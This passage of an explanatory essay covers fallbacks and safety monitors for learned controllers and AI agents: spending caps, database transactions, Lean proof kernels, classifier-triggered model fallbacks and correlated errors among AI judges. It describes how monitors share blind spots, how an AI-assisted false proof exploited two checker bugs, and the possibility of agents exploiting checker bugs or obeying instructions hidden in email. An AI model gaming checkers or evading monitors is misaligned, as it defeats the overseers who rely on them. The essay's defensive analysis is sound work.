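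The command found hidden problems in about 2.4% of its pistols only because a false story had prompted it to inspect them. But its guards went five weeks without the pistol, so even a mistaken belief that a fallback is dangerous can take it out of service.

Accidental firing would be a serious problem even at a tiny rate, because people carry loaded pistols all day and very rarely need them. If each of the Air Force's 117,864 pistols in use fired by itself once in a million days, there would be about 43 accidental shots a year.

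### When the monitor acts for no reason

Littlewood and Rushby analyse the same problem for software. A monitor that misses failures does harm only when the primary fails, which should be rare. An unwanted activation needs only the monitor to be wrong, and it can happen at any time. They limit its rate to

M₂ + F₂ × P₂

where M₂ is the rate of unwanted activations that come from anything the monitor shares with the primary, P₂ is the chance that the monitor has a fault of this kind, and F₂ is how often it would act needlessly if it did.

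In the earlier example without a shared scanner, a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor was imperfect limited missed failures to one in a million hours. Suppose the monitor is equally likely to have a fault that makes it brake needlessly once an hour. The expected rate of needless braking is then one in 1,000 hours, a thousand times the limit on missed failures.

The designer could make the two rates equal by reducing the chance of the second fault to one in a million, but that figure is extremely hard to justify. It is easier to test the monitor. About 3,000 hours without a needless activation would give 95% confidence that it acts needlessly less than once in 1,000 hours. If that is its rate when faulty, a one in 1,000 chance of a fault is enough. Any needless activation during the tests would invalidate this argument, because it would prove the monitor imperfect.

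The designer can also make a needless activation less harmful. On the A340 with the badly distributed fuel, a false alarm from a better monitor would only have sent the pilots to a checklist. On American Airlines flight 903, where the monitor's reset blanked the pilots' displays, Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a monitor was suitable. The monitor had to guess from implausible readings whether the link carrying the data was faulty, and no amount of verification would have made that guess reliable. They suggest a more fault-tolerant link, or checksums, which directly show whether data has changed in transit.

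A car's fallback could similarly begin by easing off the accelerator and brake hard only if the danger grows. This makes false alarms less harmful, but the car travels farther before it stops, so the monitor has to act earlier.

### What a fallback costs

A loaded service pistol weighs about a kilogram, roughly as much as two full rifle magazines. A soldier who carries one either carries more weight or gives up ammunition for the rifle, the weapon used in nearly all fighting. The army also has to pay for the pistol, holster, ammunition and training, and pistol practice leaves less time for rifle practice.

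A fallback controller adds almost no weight if it shares the network's computer and sensors, but then their failures affect it too. A second scanner and computer cost money in every vehicle. Checking commands can also take a lot of computing. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained networks to fly a simulated drone with a filter that planned a safe path before passing each command. The filter made each training step take about five times as long. The slowdown was much smaller in a more realistic simulator, which was already slow without the filter.

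The filter also saved some training time, because the drone no longer wasted steps on crashes. In the simple simulator, networks trained with the filter needed about 40% as many steps to reach a good score as networks trained without it.

### When the network relies on its fallback

A network that trains with a fallback may learn to depend on it. The 2022 ablation study tested this with a simulated spacecraft that had to dock slowly with another. A backup controller stepped in whenever the spacecraft was about to break a speed limit. Yang, Werner and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a filter instead of a backup. Both teams then removed the protection and tested the networks again:

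| Task and training | Success with protection | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Robot, no penalty | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Robot, penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot results in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) are the clearest. Networks trained with the filter but no penalty were worse at avoiding obstacles by themselves than networks trained with no protection, which succeeded 51.4% of the time. Penalizing each intervention largely solved this, as penalties had in the Neural Simplex pendulum test.

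Dependence was less predictable in the docking study. Ten networks were trained under each set of conditions, differing only in their random starting point, and some but not all became dependent. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, none did. A designer therefore has to test the particular network that will go into the vehicle.

The size of the penalty also matters. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments, a drone had to follow a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. With a small penalty for corrections, networks scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a penalty ten times as large, they scored 211 either way. Yet every group of networks broke the safety limits without the filter, including those that still flew the path well.

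Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to drop the filter after training, partly because noisy sensors make filters hard to run on a real robot. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. In the navigation test, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, even for networks trained with a penalty. This is a good reason to use both the penalty in training and the filter afterward.

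Some researchers treat dependence as harmless, or even useful, if the protection stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not lower the performance a network can eventually reach. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid needless corrections, and the method depends on using the same filter in training and afterwards. A manufacturer that later improves the filter may therefore have to retrain the network. If a network triggers its filter constantly, the corrections can also add up until the machine is far from its intended path, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes.

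The argument for leaving the protection on holds as long as the protection works, but hidden faults will sometimes disable it. Suppose a network needs rescuing on one trip in 1,000, and the fallback is broken 6% of the time, as with the yearly tests above. There will be about 6 unprotected failures in 100,000 trips, compared with 100 without a fallback. If the network needs rescuing 17 times as often because it has learned to rely on the fallback, the number rises to 102, and the fallback no longer makes the car safer.

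Designers can cause the same increase by approving a worse network because they expect the fallback to catch its mistakes. A manufacturer can guard against both by testing every new version in simulation with the fallback switched off and refusing to release any version that would need the fallback more often than the last.

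## Fallbacks for language models and software agents

A language model is a network trained to continue text. It becomes a software agent when a program around it turns its output into actions, such as sending a payment or running a command. A fallback for such an agent needs three things: a safe state to stop in, a check that is simpler than the task, and a simple program that can do whatever part of the task cannot wait. How much of this a designer can get depends heavily on the task:

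| Task | Safe state | Simple check | Simple program for the essential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bills | The money stays in the account | Limits on amounts and payees | Scheduled payments for rent and wages |
| Changing a database | The data as it was before the change | Permissions and a cap on changed records | A read-only mode |
| Giving medical advice | Often none | Dose limits for some drugs | A fixed message with an emergency number |

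### Moving money

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, up to £2,000 a day. If s is the amount already paid today and a is the next payment, the monitor allows the payment only if

s + a ≤ 2,000

This is a small recoverable region, and the fallback is not to pay. The company cannot lose more than £2,000 in a day, whether the agent misread an invoice or obeyed instructions a thief hid in an email. A limit on single payments would not cap the daily loss, because the agent could make a hundred payments of £499. The monitor also has to check the total and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could each request a £1,500 payment at the same moment, and both requests would pass.

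The limit does not catch a fake invoice for £1,900. A list of approved accounts would stop most of those, though the agent could still pay a real supplier twice.

If an agent that pays bills fails, it is safe to leave most bills unpaid, but not wages. An ordinary program can pay wages on a fixed date from an account the agent cannot use. The separate account ensures that the agent cannot spend the money the backup needs, just as a pistol has its own ammunition so that it still works when the main weapon runs out.

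*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends similar restrictions for agents in general, including spending budgets, rules for when to stop, and permissions limited to what the job requires. In its example, an agent that diagnoses faults in the power systems of self-driving service vehicles may carry out only actions that people have approved in advance.

### Changing a database

For decades, databases have offered transactions as a way to undo mistakes. A transaction groups changes so that either all or none take effect, and a program can inspect the result before making it permanent. Suppose an agent means to delete one customer's record but omits the condition that selects the customer, so the command deletes every record. A monitor that cancels any transaction deleting more than ten records would stop this without any information about what the agent was trying to do.

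An agent's change to a database gets harder to undo with time. Once the change is permanent, the company has to restore a backup, and last night's backup doesn't contain today's orders. If the warehouse has already posted parcels to the wrong addresses, restoring the data won't bring them back. The agent must not have permission to delete the backups, or one bad command could destroy both the database and its fallback.

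Simple rules miss changes that are permitted but wrong, such as doubling the price of the wrong product. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure must pass before taking effect. The gate enforces an approval procedure, but its check of whether a change makes sense is only probabilistic.

### Giving medical advice

Refusing to answer is safe when somebody is curious about a rare disease, but it could be fatal when somebody is describing a stroke. A fixed message with an emergency number is a better fallback, if the monitor can detect when it is needed. A program that searches for the words "chest pain" would send the message to a person asking about the chest pain a relative had during a heart attack ten years ago, and would miss a person who writes "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me".

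Some parts of medical advice are easy to check. A monitor can block any recommendation that an adult take more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual maximum. But the safe dose may be lower for someone with liver disease, and if the person hasn't mentioned the disease, neither the model nor the monitor can allow for it. Both get their information only from the conversation, much as a network and its monitor might share one laser scanner.

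Open-ended conversation is harder still. A car's monitor can predict the next state from the speed and position, but the effect of a reply depends on who reads it and what they do afterwards, perhaps days later. An explanation of how much of a drug is fatal could help a nurse and endanger someone who is suicidal. No simple program can reliably tell these readers apart, or take over the conversation and be of much use to either.

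### Proof checking

Simple checks work best on mathematical proofs. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. But it is written in Lean, a language with fixed rules for every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows them. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, whatever the AI's reasons for writing it.

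If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem remains unproved, which is a safe state. Nobody needs the theorem by a set time, so there is no essential task for a simpler program to take over.

The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The community had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
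2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several separate checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the official kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, and that nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The outside checkers read an exported copy containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

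The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak would be worse, because the AI could prove it and people might believe it had proved more. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have been misled. The Riemann hypothesis carried less of this risk because experts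 had already vetted its formal statement.

Checkers have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar made with AI assistance and published in July 2026. The disproof passed the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant code was ported from the kernel.

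The shared bug in lean4lean illustrates the familiar danger of copying. The two unrelated bugs are more worrying. A random error would almost never trigger both, but someone searching for a false proof can look for one that does, like the attacker with copies of two braking programs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

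Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. This is about as close as any software has come to Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel. A compiler fault could still defeat it, as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, so Breitner also produced a version in another language with a separate compiler. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

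Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Alpöge had found the Riemann proof with Claude, so AI from one company produced both the proof and one of the programs that checked it. The official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof and also accepted the Riemann proof directly, so nobody had to take either on trust. Otherwise, their shared origin would have been a serious common cause of failure.

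Few agent tasks have rules as exact as Lean's. A program can prove that a payment stays within a limit, but it can't prove that an invoice is honest, because there is no formal statement of that claim.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When no simple program can do the job, a designer might use another language model as the fallback. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an arrangement that looks like this. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, detect requests for help with dangerous biology and harmful answers to those requests. When a classifier flags either, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. According to Anthropic's help pages, some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the switch can be triggered by a file or search result as well as by the user's own words.

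This fallback protects against misuse by the user but does little about malfunction by the model. A misuse classifier isn't designed to flag a wrong dose that Fable 5 gives in answer to an innocent question. The weaker model is safer because it can give less help with making weapons, even if it makes all the same ordinary mistakes as Fable 5. So the two models don't need to fail independently for this purpose. The protection depends mainly on how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss.

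A needless switch also does fairly little harm, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic can therefore use a sensitive alarm, and it tells users to expect "high fallback rates" even for routine cybersecurity work. An alarm this sensitive would not work for a car's automatic brakes, because frequent needless braking would make the car undriveable.

### How often models fail together

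A second model is a much weaker protection against malfunction, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second, which is a reason to doubt a fallback made by the primary model's developer.

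The same study had models grade one another. A model overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when it had answered differently. A weaker model monitoring a stronger one would therefore flag some correct answers as wrong and miss the mistakes they share.

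Adding monitors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives enough data to calculate how often 14 substitute models would all fail when the best of 15 has failed. On a mixed set of questions, the best model was wrong 7.7% of the time and all 15 were wrong 3.3% of the time, so the other 14 were also wrong on about 43% of the best model's mistakes. On a harder set, the share was about 20%. These are the lowest possible failure rates, because they assume that somebody always knows which model is right. Chen tested four ways of choosing a model for each question,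 including a language model that picked the same one every time. None reliably beat using the best model for everything.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. The earlier formula for joint failures applies here, with the covariance written in terms of ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then

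P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. In one test, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At these correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. Halving both models' error rates would help far more than using different families, cutting the figure to 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

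The measured improvement was even smaller. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A designer who has to use a second model should therefore put its accuracy ahead of its family.

A simple program can detect some shared mistakes without having the right answer. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model is asked whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If two models both answer yes to both questions, the program can detect that each has made an error, because the two answers contradict each other. But if both models say only that 61 is more than 72, the program cannot detect the error, because their answers are consistent.

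### Proposals to use Simplex with large models

In 2026, several groups proposed putting foundation models, large models trained for many tasks, behind a Simplex-style monitor. Zheng and colleagues would do this for vehicles and drones. The model would help interpret the scene and suggest plans, and a verified controller would be ready to brake or hover. They call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote" and would start with tasks where a separate program can check the answer. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the complete design.

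Plans for agents that work only through software are less definite. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that today's systems typically have neither certified operating regions nor verified fallbacks. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats how to adapt Simplex to agents that reason badly or ignore a protocol as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows the separation of proposer and checker to test AI advice for industrial plants. An independent evaluator rules on each proposed action, but the benchmark does not protect a working plant.

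Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, have gone furthest in building such a system. Their design applies Simplex to a hierarchy of agents. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, and conventional physics software makes the final decision. The parts are at very different stages:

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| A flow solver decides whether an AI-configured aircraft simulation has worked | Tested: 74 of 100 runs reached a settled solution |
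| An agent hands over to a validated fallback when its input is unfamiliar or its output uncertain | Designed, but not yet built into every agent |
| A team of simulated aircraft keeps its distance | The controller aims for it, with no verified rule |
| A physics check can block commands to a small nuclear reactor | Research target |

In one simulation, a network was 90% confident in settings that did not work, and the solver exposed the mistake. This is good evidence for letting the solver decide. But simulation is the best-tested part of the system, and a failure there does the least harm because it wastes only computer time. There is much less evidence that the fallback would work for the reactor, which needs the protection most.

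### The EU's rule on backups

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows developers to do this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore optional. The article does not require the backup to fail independently of the primary system, so a second copy of the same model could arguably count as redundancy.

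An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate safety laws. An agent that only pays a company's bills is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its spending limit would be up to the company.
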